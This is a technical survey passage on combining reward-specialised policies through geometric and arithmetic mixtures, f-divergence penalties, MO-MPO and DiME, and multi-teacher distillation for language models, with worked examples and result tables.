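*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) shows this with two policies that each write two tokens. Both policies start with token 0 with probability 3/8 and token 1 with probability 5/8. After token 0, both choose evenly between two endings. After token 1, one policy chooses the first ending 90% of the time, and the other chooses the second 90% of the time.

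With equal weights, the square roots of the products for the two responses that start with token 0 add up to 3/8. For the two that start with token 1, they add up to 5/8 × 2√(0.9 × 0.1), which is also 3/8. The correct mixture therefore starts with each token half the time. But the policies assign the same probabilities to the first token, so combining them token by token leaves the probability of token 1 at 5/8.

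The exact rule multiplies each token's combined probability by an extra factor, the sum of Π πᵢ^wᵢ over all possible continuations of the response. This factor is small when the policies disagree on later tokens, as they do after token 1. Practical methods leave it out because there are too many continuations to sum over.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the predictions that GPT-2, a small model, makes for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying token by token favoured vague endings such as "a great guy", because both prompts make "a" a likely next word. Multiplying the probabilities of complete answers favoured "Carl Sagan". Both sets of scores were then compared, over 200 completions, with the model's probabilities for a single prompt that asked for someone who was both a physicist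 and an author. The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-answer scores and 0.090 for the token-by-token scores.

One correction is to generate several complete responses and choose between them. For each response, Kurennoy and colleagues record ρ, the product of the sums the decoder used to rescale the probabilities at each step. A low ρ means the policies disagreed. The algorithm starts with the first response, goes through the others in turn, and switches to each new one with probability min(1, ρ_new/ρ_current). In the two-token example, a single comparison lowers the probability of starting with token 1 from 0.625 to 0.531.

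They tested this on school mathematics problems, with one specialist trained for accuracy and another for brevity. Choosing among three responses raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points over plain token-by-token decoding and shortened answers by 11 to 26 tokens. A majority vote among 17 responses was more accurate than the correction with the same 17, but its answers were longer. On conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, the correction lowered helpfulness, raised harmlessness, and reduced the weighted score in two of three settings. These results are consistent with the theory, which guarantees an improvement in reward minus the KL penalty, not in the reward itself.

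The method can only choose among responses the decoder has already written. If a response consists of many independent repetitions of the two-token example, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with its length. Chan and colleagues make corrections earlier, by developing several partial responses in parallel and regularly replacing the less promising ones with copies of the others. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the final reward that each partial response will lead to and, at every step, favours the objective that is doing worst, with a KL penalty. It does not mix trained policies.

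### Other penalties and barrier functions

Reverse KL belongs to a family of penalties called f-divergences:

D_f(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y) f( π(y)/π₀(y) ),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the reverse KL, and f(x) = −log x gives the forward KL.

Moving a little probability to response y earns r(y) and adds β f′(π(y)/π₀(y)) to the penalty, where f′ is the slope of f. At the optimum, the difference between the two must be the same for every response the policy gives, or shifting probability between them would help. If this holds for every response, each specialist's f′(πᵢ/π₀) equals its reward divided by β, up to a constant, and the optimum π* for the weighted sum satisfies

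f′(π*/π₀) = Σ wᵢ f′(πᵢ/π₀) + constant.

For the reverse KL, f′ is a logarithm plus 1, and averaging logarithms gives the geometric mixture. For the forward KL, f′(x) = −1/x, so the rule becomes

π*(y) = π₀(y) / ( k + Σ wᵢ π₀(y)/πᵢ(y) ),

where k makes the probabilities sum to 1. The constant k is now inside the formula, and rescaling at the end cannot replace it.

With a forward-KL penalty and the same numbers as before, the specialists are (0.67, 0.07, 0.26) and (0.07, 0.67, 0.26). The correct combination gives C 62% of the time, compared with 37% for a geometric mixture of these specialists and 49% for the formula without k. MOD leaves out k because finding it requires a sum over all responses, so its forward-KL rule is approximate even for single-token responses.

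The formula also works only if the specialists' rewards can be inferred from their probabilities. Shi and colleagues call f a barrier function if it has no finite slope at zero. For the penalties in common use, the slope falls without limit as x approaches zero, so removing the last bit of probability from a response always raises the penalty more than it raises the expected reward. The optimal policy therefore gives some probability to every response that the reference can give, and the probabilities show how good each one is. Both KL divergences and the Jensen–Shannon divergence use barrier functions, but total variation and chi-squared do not.

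The chi-squared penalty, f(x) = (x − 1)², has no barrier. In the three-response problem with this penalty, β = 0.03 and a uniform reference, the optimum for source 1 is "always A" and the optimum for source 2 is "always B", whether c is 0.4 or 0.8. But the optimum for the average reward chooses A and B with equal probability when c = 0.4, and always chooses C when c = 0.8. The specialists are identical in the two cases, so no method that uses only the specialists can find the optimum in both. Shi and colleagues prove that for any f without a barrier, every such method loses an arbitrarily large amount of reward on some problem.

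A barrier guarantees that the information exists, but training may not capture it accurately. With a reverse-KL penalty, c = 0.8 and β = 0.01, the specialist for source 1 should give C about once in 500 million responses. C would almost never appear in the sampled responses used for training, so its learned probability would probably be far off. A good compromise is easier to recover from specialists trained with a strong penalty.

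Shi and colleagues tested MOD on safety data with four barrier penalties, including the reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. MOD generally did better than parameter averaging. With the reverse KL, it did slightly worse than a method that retrains for each set of weights.

### Constraints with a KL penalty

A designer who would rather set minimum levels than weights can also use the Gibbs formula. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, maximise one objective subject to lower bounds on the others. Their method, MOPO, trains a single policy from comparisons and needs no reward model. Let Pₖ(y) be the probability that people prefer y to a random alternative on objective k, the same win rate that defines a Borda score. The optimum is then

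π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( (P₁(y) + λ₂P₂(y) + … + λ_K P_K(y)) / β ),

where λₖ is the multiplier for the bound on objective k. MOPO trains the policy to imitate responses from the data, weighted by the exponential factor. Estimates from limited data can make a bound look satisfied when it isn't, so MOPO applies each bound to a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

Every so often, the algorithm replaces the reference with a recent version of the policy and sets each bound to a fraction of the level already reached, so the designer does not need to know in advance which levels are achievable. But a moving reference weakens the penalty. If the weights stay fixed and each of n rounds reaches its optimum, the result is the same as training once with β/n. In the earlier example with β = 0.25 and equal weights, five rounds would raise the probability of C from 62% to over 99%. PRISM also updates its reference,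 which weakens its penalty in the same way.

Agnihotri and colleagues used five language models to compare MOPO with other methods for training on multiple objectives. With Zephyr-7B, MOPO scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness. The strongest alternative was PARM, which trains one reward model that takes the user's weights for the objectives as input, and it scored 0.45 and 0.48. With Mistral-7B, PARM scored higher on helpfulness (0.48 against 0.45), and both methods scored 0.47 on harmlessness. With three objectives on Zephyr-7B, MOPO did better than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humour (0.22 against 0.17), but worse on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23).

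One version of MOPO uses a "log-barrier", a penalty that grows as the policy approaches one of the bounds. This differs from the barrier functions above.

### Choosing the weights after training

*MPO* (Mixing Preference Optimization; Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) combines policies that have already been trained, each on one source. If the designer supplies the weights, the method is the geometric mixture of these policies. Otherwise, it looks for the weights that produce the max-min policy, which serves the worst-off source as well as possible.

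Comparing sources requires a common zero point, which MaxMin-RLHF lacked. MPO replaces each reward with

rᵢ(y) − β log Zᵢ = β log( πᵢ(y)/π₀(y) ).

With this normalisation, the penalised objective for source i equals −β KL(π‖πᵢ), which is zero for the source's own specialist and negative for every other policy. MPO therefore minimises the largest KL divergence from any specialist, which is the same as minimising the largest alignment gap as Chakraborty and colleagues define it. In the example, both sources have a gap of 0.18 under the equal mixture.

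The normalisation removes arbitrary constants but not arbitrary scales. Doubling one person's rewards still makes their specialist more extreme and changes the mixture.

Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is a geometric mixture, and that its weights minimise the average over prompts of

log Σ Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ,

where the sum is over responses. The sum is 1 if all the specialists agree and smaller if they don't, so the search settles on the weights that expose the most disagreement. The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it samples a prompt and several responses from the reference, estimates how the logarithm changes with each weight, and multiplies the weights by an exponential correction before rescaling them to sum to 1. The final weights are the average over all rounds. Because the responses come from the reference, the estimate has to divide by their reference probabilities.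 The formula in the paper does this, but the printed algorithm does not.

The smaller experiment used LLaMA 3.2-3B to write film reviews, with one specialist for positive sentiment and one for brevity. The weight on sentiment settled at 0.386. This mixture did better on the worst-case objective than six other weightings and a policy trained on the pooled preferences. The pooled policy largely failed to produce positive reviews.

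The larger experiment trained three specialists from Qwen 2.5-7B with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred each combined model's answers to the reference model's, excluding ties.

| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rewarded soups | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 44.8% |
| | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 44.6% |
| | MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 46.3% |
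| 0.5 | Rewarded soups | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| | MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% |

MPO had the highest minimum over the three objectives in both settings. At β = 0.1, it led rewarded soups by only 1.5 points, its average was lower, and its answers were less helpful than the reference policy's. The result at β = 0.5 is more convincing because MPO was the only method to beat the reference on all three objectives. Rewarded soups used equal weights throughout, so some of MPO's advantage may come from choosing better weights rather than from multiplying probabilities.

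At β = 0.1, the weight on the humour specialist fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmlessness specialist already scoring well on humour. At β = 0.5, all three specialists were needed. Leaving out the helpfulness specialist reduced the normalised helpfulness score from 0.05 to −0.11, and leaving out either of the others also reduced the score for its objective below zero.

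MPO avoids a new round of reinforcement learning, but all the specialists must stay in memory while the combined model is in use, and adding an objective requires searching for the weights again.

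## Combining improved policies with KL divergence

The geometric mixture multiplies the probabilities of fully trained policies. A designer can also average the probabilities. Both mixtures come from minimising a KL divergence, and its direction determines which one results. Another option is to improve the policy a little for each objective and combine the results after every step.

### Two directions, two mixtures

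Let π₁, …, π_K be policies for one prompt, with non-negative weights w₁, …, w_K that sum to 1. Suppose we want the policy π with the smallest weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, Σ wₖ KL(π‖πₖ). Let g be the geometric mixture, so that Π πₖ(y)^wₖ = Z·g(y), where Z makes the probabilities of g sum to 1. Then

Σ wₖ KL(π‖πₖ) = Σ π(y) log π(y) − Σ π(y) log( Z·g(y) ) = KL(π‖g) − log Z.

Z does not depend on π, and KL(π‖g) is zero only when π = g. The geometric mixture is therefore the only minimum.

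For the forward KL, let m = Σ wₖπₖ be the arithmetic mixture. The only part of Σ wₖ KL(πₖ‖π) that depends on π is −Σ m(y) log π(y), and rearranging gives

Σ wₖ KL(πₖ‖π) = KL(m‖π) + Σ wₖ KL(πₖ‖m).

The last term does not depend on π, so the minimum is at π = m. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) lists both results and calls the two mixtures log-linear and linear pooling.

The table combines the single-reward optima for the three-response problem, with β = 0.25, a uniform reference and equal weights.

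| c | Mixture | A | B | C | Expected reward for each source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Arithmetic | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | Geometric | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | Arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | Geometric | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The arithmetic mixture amounts to picking one of the two specialists at random and using its response. It keeps both favourites, and C is no more common than under either specialist. The geometric mixture moves toward C, which is better for both sources when C is a good compromise and slightly worse for them when it is a poor one.

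### The MO-MPO algorithm

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use the arithmetic mixture during training. They had robots in mind, whose objectives come in units as different as square feet of floor cleaned and kilowatt-hours of power. Their algorithm is a multi-objective version of Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation, or MO-MPO. (It has no connection with Mixing Preference Optimization, which shares the abbreviation MPO.) It repeats four steps:

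1. **Evaluate.** For each objective k, train a network to estimate Qₖ(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π_old.
2. **Sample.** Draw states from stored experience and, for each state, draw some actions from π_old, typically 20.
3. **Improve.** For each objective, find the action distribution qₖ with the highest average Qₖ, subject to KL(qₖ‖π_old) ≤ εₖ on average over states.
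4. **Fit.** Train one policy π to maximise Σₖ E[ Σₐ qₖ(a|s) log π(a|s) ], with a separate limit on how far π may move from π_old. This policy becomes the next π_old.

In step 1, every network has to estimate the return that follows when the combined policy chooses the later actions. If a network instead used its own objective's best action at each later step, it would overestimate the return, because the other objectives also influence what the robot does.

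The solution of step 3 is a Gibbs target with π_old as the reference:

qₖ(a|s) = π_old(a|s) exp( Qₖ(s,a)/ηₖ ) / Zₖ(s).

The temperature ηₖ has the role that β had before, but the designer doesn't choose it. The designer chooses the limit εₖ, and the algorithm finds the temperature that goes with it. The Lagrangian for step 3 is the average Qₖ minus η times (KL − εₖ). For a fixed η, the best distribution makes the average Qₖ minus η·KL equal to the average of η log Zₖ(s), as in the derivation of the Gibbs target. Adding the remaining term gives the dual function

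D(η) = η εₖ + η E[ log Zₖ(s) ], where Zₖ(s) is the average of exp( Qₖ(s,a)/η ) over the actions of π_old.

The algorithm minimises D with a few gradient steps per update. The slope of D is εₖ − KL(qₖ‖π_old), so the KL divergence equals εₖ at the minimum. The exception is when π_old already chooses the objective's best action almost every time, so that the divergence cannot reach εₖ.

Multiplying an objective's rewards by ten multiplies Qₖ by ten. The new dual function at 10η is

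10η εₖ + 10η E[ log of the average of exp( 10Qₖ/(10η) ) ] = 10·D(η).

Its minimum is therefore at ten times the old temperature, so Qₖ/ηₖ and qₖ stay the same. In the three-response problem with c = 0.8, a uniform π_old and a limit of 0.1, the temperature for source 1 is 0.83 and its improved distribution is (0.48, 0.14, 0.38). If source 1's rewards are ten times as large, the temperature is 8.3 and the distribution is the same. Adding a constant to the rewards also has no effect, as with any Gibbs target.

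Step 4 minimises the sum of KL(qₖ‖π), so it would produce the equal-weight arithmetic mixture if there were no limit on how far the policy could move. Preferences affect the result only through the εₖ. In the example, source 2's distribution is (0.14, 0.48, 0.38), and the mixture is (0.31, 0.31, 0.38). C is already slightly more likely than before, although averaging the finished specialists made it less likely. The arithmetic and geometric mixtures are almost the same when the distributions are close together, so small steps can find a compromise that one large step misses.

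Step size also affects where training ends. With c = 0.8, exact calculations and a limit of 0.1 for both sources, repeated updates settle on a policy that chooses C 81% of the time. This rises to 98% with limits of 0.01 and falls to 7% with limits of 0.5. With c = 0.4 and equal limits, the policy settles on the coin flip between A and B, which no fixed weights can single out.

### Experiments against weighted sums

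Abdolmaleki and colleagues compare MO-MPO with a version that adds up the Q-values using fixed weights and then computes a single improved distribution. The rest of the algorithm is the same.

The smallest test has one state and three actions. "Right" is best for the first objective, "left" is best for the second, and "up" is a compromise. MO-MPO and the weighted sum both learned to go up when the preferences were equal, right when they favoured the first objective, and left when they favoured the second. The researchers then multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20 without changing any settings. The weighted sum now chose right in all three cases, while MO-MPO learned the same policies as before. A designer who knew about the change could have corrected the weights, but MO-MPO doesn't require this knowledge.

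In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark, a submarine moves around an 11 × 10 grid with ten treasures. More valuable treasures are further away, and each move subtracts 1 point. With 101 different weights, the weighted sum found eight of the ten Pareto-optimal policies. MO-MPO found all ten, but with 303 combinations of limits. Abdolmaleki and colleagues expect that better-chosen weights would have found all ten too, so this test shows that MO-MPO can find all the Pareto-optimal policies but doesn't show that weighted sums can't.

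The larger simulated tasks were for a humanoid to run while saving energy, and for a five-fingered robotic hand to press a block or turn a dial without hitting it hard. A third task for the hand was to touch, lift and turn a peg, and these objectives did not conflict. The comparison uses hypervolume, which measures the range of returns, starting from a fixed poor result, that at least one trained policy equals or beats. Larger values are better, but only figures in the same row are comparable.

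| Task | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running, 100 settings | 6.4 million | 7.1 million |
| Humanoid running, 3 settings | 5.0 million | 5.9 million |
| The same, energy penalty × 10 | 26 million | 69 million |
| Hand, pressing a block | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Hand, turning a dial | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Hand, orienting a peg | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Humanoid copying motion capture | 3.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁶ |

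MO-MPO's lead is modest except in the third row, where the researchers multiplied the penalty by ten but kept the old weights. MO-MPO also learned faster. Partway through training on the first task, its hypervolume was 3.3 million, compared with 1.1 million for the weighted sum.

Training separate Q-networks mattered more than how they were combined. On the task with the larger penalty, a single network trained on the weighted sum of the rewards reached a hypervolume of 2.2 million, about a twelfth of that reached by the weighted sum of separate Q-values. Some of this difference may come from the energy penalty, which the single network had to learn along with the task reward, while the other two methods computed it directly from the action.

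The weighted sum had a higher hypervolume than MO-MPO on motion capture, where a humanoid copies about 40 minutes of recorded human movement and five rewards measure different kinds of similarity. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that extreme policies nobody wants can raise the hypervolume. No weighted-sum policy dominated an MO-MPO policy, and the only weighted-sum policies that were not dominated themselves had very high or very low scores for matching joint velocities. They also saw less jitter in the feet with MO-MPO. They trained only a handful of policies with each method, so neither argument is conclusive.

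A real robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole while keeping the forces on its wrist low. MO-MPO used limits of 0.1 for the task and 0.05 for the force, and the weighted sum used weights of 0.95 and 0.05 in one run and 0.8 and 0.2 in another. Each weighted-sum policy concentrated on one objective early in training. The MO-MPO policy improved on both, and throughout training it did about as well on each objective as the weighted-sum policy that favoured it. This comparison is based on three training runs, one per setting.

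### Differences in scale and differences in importance

Because MO-MPO ignores the units of each reward, it also ignores how much is at stake. Suppose source 2 gives B a reward of 0.001 and C a reward of 0.0008, instead of 1 and 0.8. The algorithm lowers the temperature a thousandfold, and source 2 has as much influence as before. This is right if only the units changed. But if the choice of response hardly matters to source 2, or if the tiny differences are errors in the estimated Q-values, the policy gives up some of source 1's return for almost no benefit. Every objective pulls the policy toward some actions over others, unless all the actions tie exactly.

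A small calculation makes the comparison with other methods clearer. When the limit is small, KL(qₖ‖π_old) is approximately σₖ²/(2ηₖ²), where σₖ is the typical spread of Qₖ between actions in the same state. Setting this equal to εₖ gives

1/ηₖ ≈ √(2εₖ) / σₖ.

The update then resembles one for a weighted sum of the objectives, with this weight on objective k. GDPO also divides each reward by its standard deviation, but separately for each prompt. MO-MPO uses one temperature for all states, so if an objective matters in only a few states, most of its allowed KL divergence occurs there. The noise problem is therefore less severe than in GDPO, unless the actions barely differ on an objective in every state.

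The formula also shows why a limit does not express a trade-off between returns. If engineers discover that hard collisions cost ten times as much in repairs as they had thought, and multiply the collision penalty by ten, MO-MPO will still learn the same policy. To give the penalty ten times the weight, they would have to raise its limit about 100-fold, which spans the entire range that Abdolmaleki and colleagues generally use, from 0.001 to 0.1. Even then, the relative weight would not stay fixed, because σₖ changes as the policy changes. The researchers acknowledge that a choice of limits does not correspond to any particular weighted sum.

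They advise giving equally important objectives equal limits, and giving the task a higher limit than the penalties, since a robot trained mostly to avoid penalties will learn to stay still. Training becomes unstable if the limits are too high while the Q-values are still unreliable, and slow if the limits are too low. This advice helps a designer who has only a rough sense of priorities. But the wind-farm operator who knows what a unit of wear costs has more precise information than the limits can express, and should probably use a weighted sum.

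### Moving the preferences into the fitting step

In a follow-up, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the separate improved distributions but express preferences as weights αₖ in the fitting step, which now minimises

Σ αₖ KL(qₖ‖π).

This method is called Distillation of a Mixture of Experts (DiME). An objective's weight is easier to interpret than a KL limit because it is the share of that objective's distribution in the mixture. The weights also work with improvement methods that cannot meet a KL limit exactly, such as policy gradients. When the temperatures come from KL limits, DiME is unaffected by the scale of the rewards, so it too can amplify differences that don't matter.

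The two minimisation results show how DiME differs from a weighted sum. If all objectives have the same temperature η, the improved policy for the weighted sum is proportional to π_old(a|s) exp( Σ αₖQₖ(s,a)/η ), which is the geometric mixture of the separate improved policies qₖ. DiME instead fits the policy to their arithmetic mixture.

One test used a continuous action a and two objectives to minimize, 1 − exp(−(a − 1)²) and 1 − exp(−(a + 1)²). The weighted sum found only actions near a = 1 and a = −1, whatever its weights, while DiME found actions along the whole range between them. The middle action, a = 0, scores 0.63 on each objective. Choosing 1 or −1 with equal probability does better, averaging 0.49 on each, so the middle action is worth finding only if the policy must be deterministic or each outcome matters separately, as with the poor compromise C.

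The researchers also repeated the humanoid running task with the energy penalty multiplied by ten. DiME's results hardly changed. The weighted sum with a weight of 0.05 on the penalty had worked well at the original scale, but its policies now earned no task reward.

### Learning from fixed data and from a teacher

Most of the 2021 paper treats "stay close to known behaviour" as one of the objectives. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try new ones during training. Its estimates for actions outside the data may be badly wrong, so most methods keep the learned policy close to π_b, the policy that produced the data. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use log( π_b(a|s)/π_old(a|s) ) as the second objective, with weight α.

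With a temperature of 1, the improved distribution for this objective is π_old × π_b/π_old, which equals π_b. DiME therefore trains the policy on a mixture of its own actions, reweighted by their estimated returns, and plain imitation of the data. In the weighted sum, if α equals the temperature, π_old cancels and leaves π_b(a|s) exp( (1 − α)Q(s,a)/α ). This distribution only reweights recorded actions, which is safer when the estimates are poor but prevents training from exploiting a promising action that is missing from the data.

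On nine simulated control tasks from the RL Unplugged benchmark, average scores were 339 for pure imitation, 666 for the weighted sum and 771 for a DiME policy that takes α as an input. A version of DiME that imitates good recorded actions more strongly than bad ones averaged 783 and beat the weighted sum on all nine tasks. On nine tasks from a second benchmark, D4RL, neither method was clearly better. In the two largest mazes, the weighted sum succeeded 87% and 78% of the time, compared with 62% and 51% for DiME with plain imitation. The DiME version that favors good actions did about as well as the weighted sum in the mazes but worse on all three kitchen tasks.

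These scores use the best α for each task, which varied a lot between tasks. Finding it requires running the policies in the environment, which may be impossible in a real offline problem. Training one policy for all values of α at least avoids a separate training run for each.

In the fine-tuning experiments, the agent could act in the environment and consult a teacher policy. For three humanoid tasks, the teacher was a half-trained policy for standing. Among fixed weights, DiME did best with a teacher weight of 0.25 for these tasks and 0.5 for two robot-arm tasks. The weighted sum did not beat learning the humanoid tasks from scratch at any fixed weight tried, because the two objectives had such different scales.

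Abdolmaleki and colleagues then let training adjust α, much like a Lagrange multiplier. The weight on the teacher rises while the expected return is below a chosen level and falls once it is above. With this change, DiME and the weighted sum performed equally well. Both learned much faster than a policy trained from scratch and ended up better than one that only imitated the teacher. So DiME's advantage in these experiments was that its fixed weights were easier to choose, and this advantage disappeared when training adjusted the weights.

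### Later methods

*A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to safety constraints. Its method, Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), treats the reward and each cost as separate objectives and learns which preferences between them satisfy the constraints. The ordinary Lagrangian method is a special case. Another version learns a set of policies that satisfy constraints, for designers who don't know the exact limit in advance. Designers can state the required level of each cost directly, which gives the preferences a meaning that the limits in MO-MPO lack.

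*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) combines the objectives' gradients instead of their improved policies. When the policy violates a constraint, the algorithm follows that constraint's gradient until the policy is safe again. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports a better balance between reward and safety violations than LP3 in simulated robot tasks.

For language models, PRISM is the method most similar to MO-MPO. Liang and colleagues argue that adding rewards together before an update makes them compete within it. Like MO-MPO, PRISM normalises each reward so that units don't matter, but it never fits a single policy to the improved ones. With K rewards, it therefore has to compute K + 1 sets of predictions in parallel for every token. Updates for different rewards can also still conflict in the network that the policies share, so the rewards are not fully separated.

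## Merging reward specialists into one policy

A developer can train one ordinary model to imitate the specialists, which avoids the extra predictions that PRISM and multi-objective decoding need for every token. Several companies built large models this way in 2026.

### On-policy distillation

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The simplest method is to train the student on text that the teacher wrote. But when the student later writes for itself, a small mistake can lead to a context unlike anything in the teacher's text, and the student has not learned how to continue from there. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student do the writing:

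1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and, at each position, computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position toward the teacher's.

The standard loss is the reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), added up over all positions. As Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, explain, training on this loss works like reinforcement learning in which each token yₜ earns the reward

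rₜ = log( π_T(yₜ) / π(yₜ) ),

where π_T is the teacher, π is the student, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 50%, the reward is log 2.5, or 0.92. If the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −1.39. A response of 500 tokens therefore produces 500 rewards, while a grader in GRPO usually gives one score to the whole response.

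If the teacher is the Gibbs target for its own reward, minimising the student's reverse KL to the teacher solves the same problem as the teacher's original training, without using the reward again. A student distilled from an imperfect teacher copies its flaws.

### One teacher for each prompt

With several teachers, the usual method sends each prompt x to a single teacher d(x) and minimises

E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_d(x)(·|x) ) ].

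Mathematics prompts go to the mathematics specialist, coding prompts go to the coding specialist, and so on.

*Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter language model that learned from seven teachers. Six trained with GRPO in areas such as mathematics, tool use and chat, and the seventh learned software engineering from successful examples. The developers had graders for 13 domains but decided against training one policy on all of them, because the graders differed greatly in speed and in how much their rewards varied, and because mixing unrelated rewards would have linked otherwise separate failures. During distillation, the student received only the log-probability that the assigned teacher gave to each token the student wrote, and no rewards from the graders. The main results compare Motif 3 with other companies' models, so they do not show how much performance it lost relative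 to its teachers, or whether a single mixed run would have done worse.

*OneReason Technical Report* (2026) gives more direct evidence for separate training. OneReason recommends videos, products, advertisements and live streams on the Chinese platform Kuaishou. It can recommend something immediately or reason in words first. Reasoning first gave worse results than recommending immediately when reinforcement learning mixed the domains, but consistently better results when training covered only one domain. The developers therefore trained a specialist in each domain and then combined the specialists, using either multi-teacher distillation or supervised training on selected responses.

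These methods work because the rewards mostly apply to different prompts. The same response does not have to be both correct algebra and correct code, so a large enough student could match every teacher on that teacher's own prompts. Training on one teacher's prompts can still make the student worse on another's, because all the updates change the same parameters.

Routing cannot help when the rewards conflict on the same prompt. The three-response problem has only one prompt. With c = 0.8 and β = 0.25, if the router sends that prompt to the specialist for source 1, the student learns to give A 68% of the time and B 1% of the time, regardless of what source 2 rewards.

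The developers have to settle such conflicts while training the specialists. Motif 3's chat teacher covers dialogue quality, instruction following and safety. On Korean chat tasks, its default grader gives a reward of 0 to a response that fails any of eight criteria, and between 0.5 and 1.5 to the others, depending on their length. Another teacher receives 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partly correct one, 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. If partly correct answers are impossible, this teacher maximizes its expected reward by declining whenever its chance of being right is below a third. These rewards use gates and weights like those in earlier sections, and the student learns the resulting behavior through distillation.

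*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection, with one specialist for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Some of the second specialist's training tasks required it to ask users for missing information. As a side effect, it began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and the developers added penalties to stop this.

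Beam also goes beyond strict routing. For instruction following, long-context tasks and questions about supplied material, the developers choose one of the two experts at random for each response, with equal probability. Each prompt gets eight responses, so both experts usually score some of them. At any position in the text, the expected loss is

½ KL(π‖π₁) + ½ KL(π‖π₂).

The geometric mixture minimises this sum, so the student learns to favour tokens to which both experts assign fairly high probability. This settles conflicts on the same prompt, using equal weights that the developers chose in advance.

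Before distillation, the developers fine-tuned the student on both experts' training data and on text the experts had written. With fine-tuning alone, the student did not match the performance of both experts. The report says that distillation closed the remaining gap, and that the student broadly matched its teachers.

### Mixing teachers at every token

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SMOPD*, start from the observation that no router can separate rewards that apply to the same prompt. Their method, Specialize-and-Merge Online Policy Distillation (SMOPD), came out in August 2026. With two rewards, it works as follows:

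1. Train two teachers from the same model with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. For tool calling, one teacher puts a weight of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on format, and the other reverses these weights.
2. Let the student write responses, and have both teachers compute next-token probabilities at every position.
3. Average the two teachers' probabilities with equal weights, keeping only the 16 largest entries.
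4. Train the student to minimise the forward KL from this average, KL(average‖student), plus an ordinary GDPO loss with equal weights on the two rewards.

Wang and colleagues chose the forward KL to keep the student from assigning low probability to tokens that only one teacher predicts with high probability. For example, one teacher may assign high probability to the markup around a tool call, and another to the arguments inside it.

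SMOPD's target is an arithmetic mixture of the teachers at each token, which differs from an arithmetic mixture of whole responses. Suppose one teacher starts a response with a certain token 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If the student were imitating a teacher picked at random for the whole response, it should give the first teacher a weight of 0.9 after that token. SMOPD keeps the weights at 0.5. This lets the student switch between teachers within a response, but it also relies on each teacher's predictions after text that the teacher would rarely have written.

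The table shows the tool-calling results. The total is the accuracy reward plus 1 for correct format. API-Bank is a separate tool-use test in which a language model reviewed the answers that failed an exact match.

| Model | Method | Accuracy reward | Correct format | Total reward | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GRPO | 1.737 | 5.0% | 1.787 | 79.4% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 1.761 | 8.8% | 1.849 | 83.6% |
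| 1.5B | Accuracy teacher | 1.779 | 1.2% | 1.791 | 80.9% |
| 1.5B | Format teacher | 1.771 | 97.5% | 2.746 | 80.2% |
| 1.5B | SMOPD | 1.765 | 97.5% | 2.740 | 87.1% |
| 3B | GRPO | 1.783 | 97.5% | 2.758 | 72.2% |
| 3B | GDPO | 1.753 | 97.5% | 2.728 | 76.4% |
| 3B | Accuracy teacher | 1.795 | 95.0% | 2.745 | 76.9% |
| 3B | Format teacher | 1.740 | 97.2% | 2.712 | 77.9% |
| 3B | SMOPD | 1.763 | 97.5% | 2.738 | 77.4% |

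With the 1.5B model, correct formatting rose from 8.8% under GDPO (7 of 80 test prompts) to 97.5% under SMOPD (78 of 80). But the format teacher alone also reached 97.5%, with a slightly higher accuracy reward than SMOPD, so changing GDPO's weights was enough to fix the format problem. At 3B, GRPO and GDPO already reached 97.5%, and GRPO had the highest total reward. Merging helped most clearly on API-Bank, where the 1.5B SMOPD model scored 3.5 points above GDPO and 6.9 above the format teacher.

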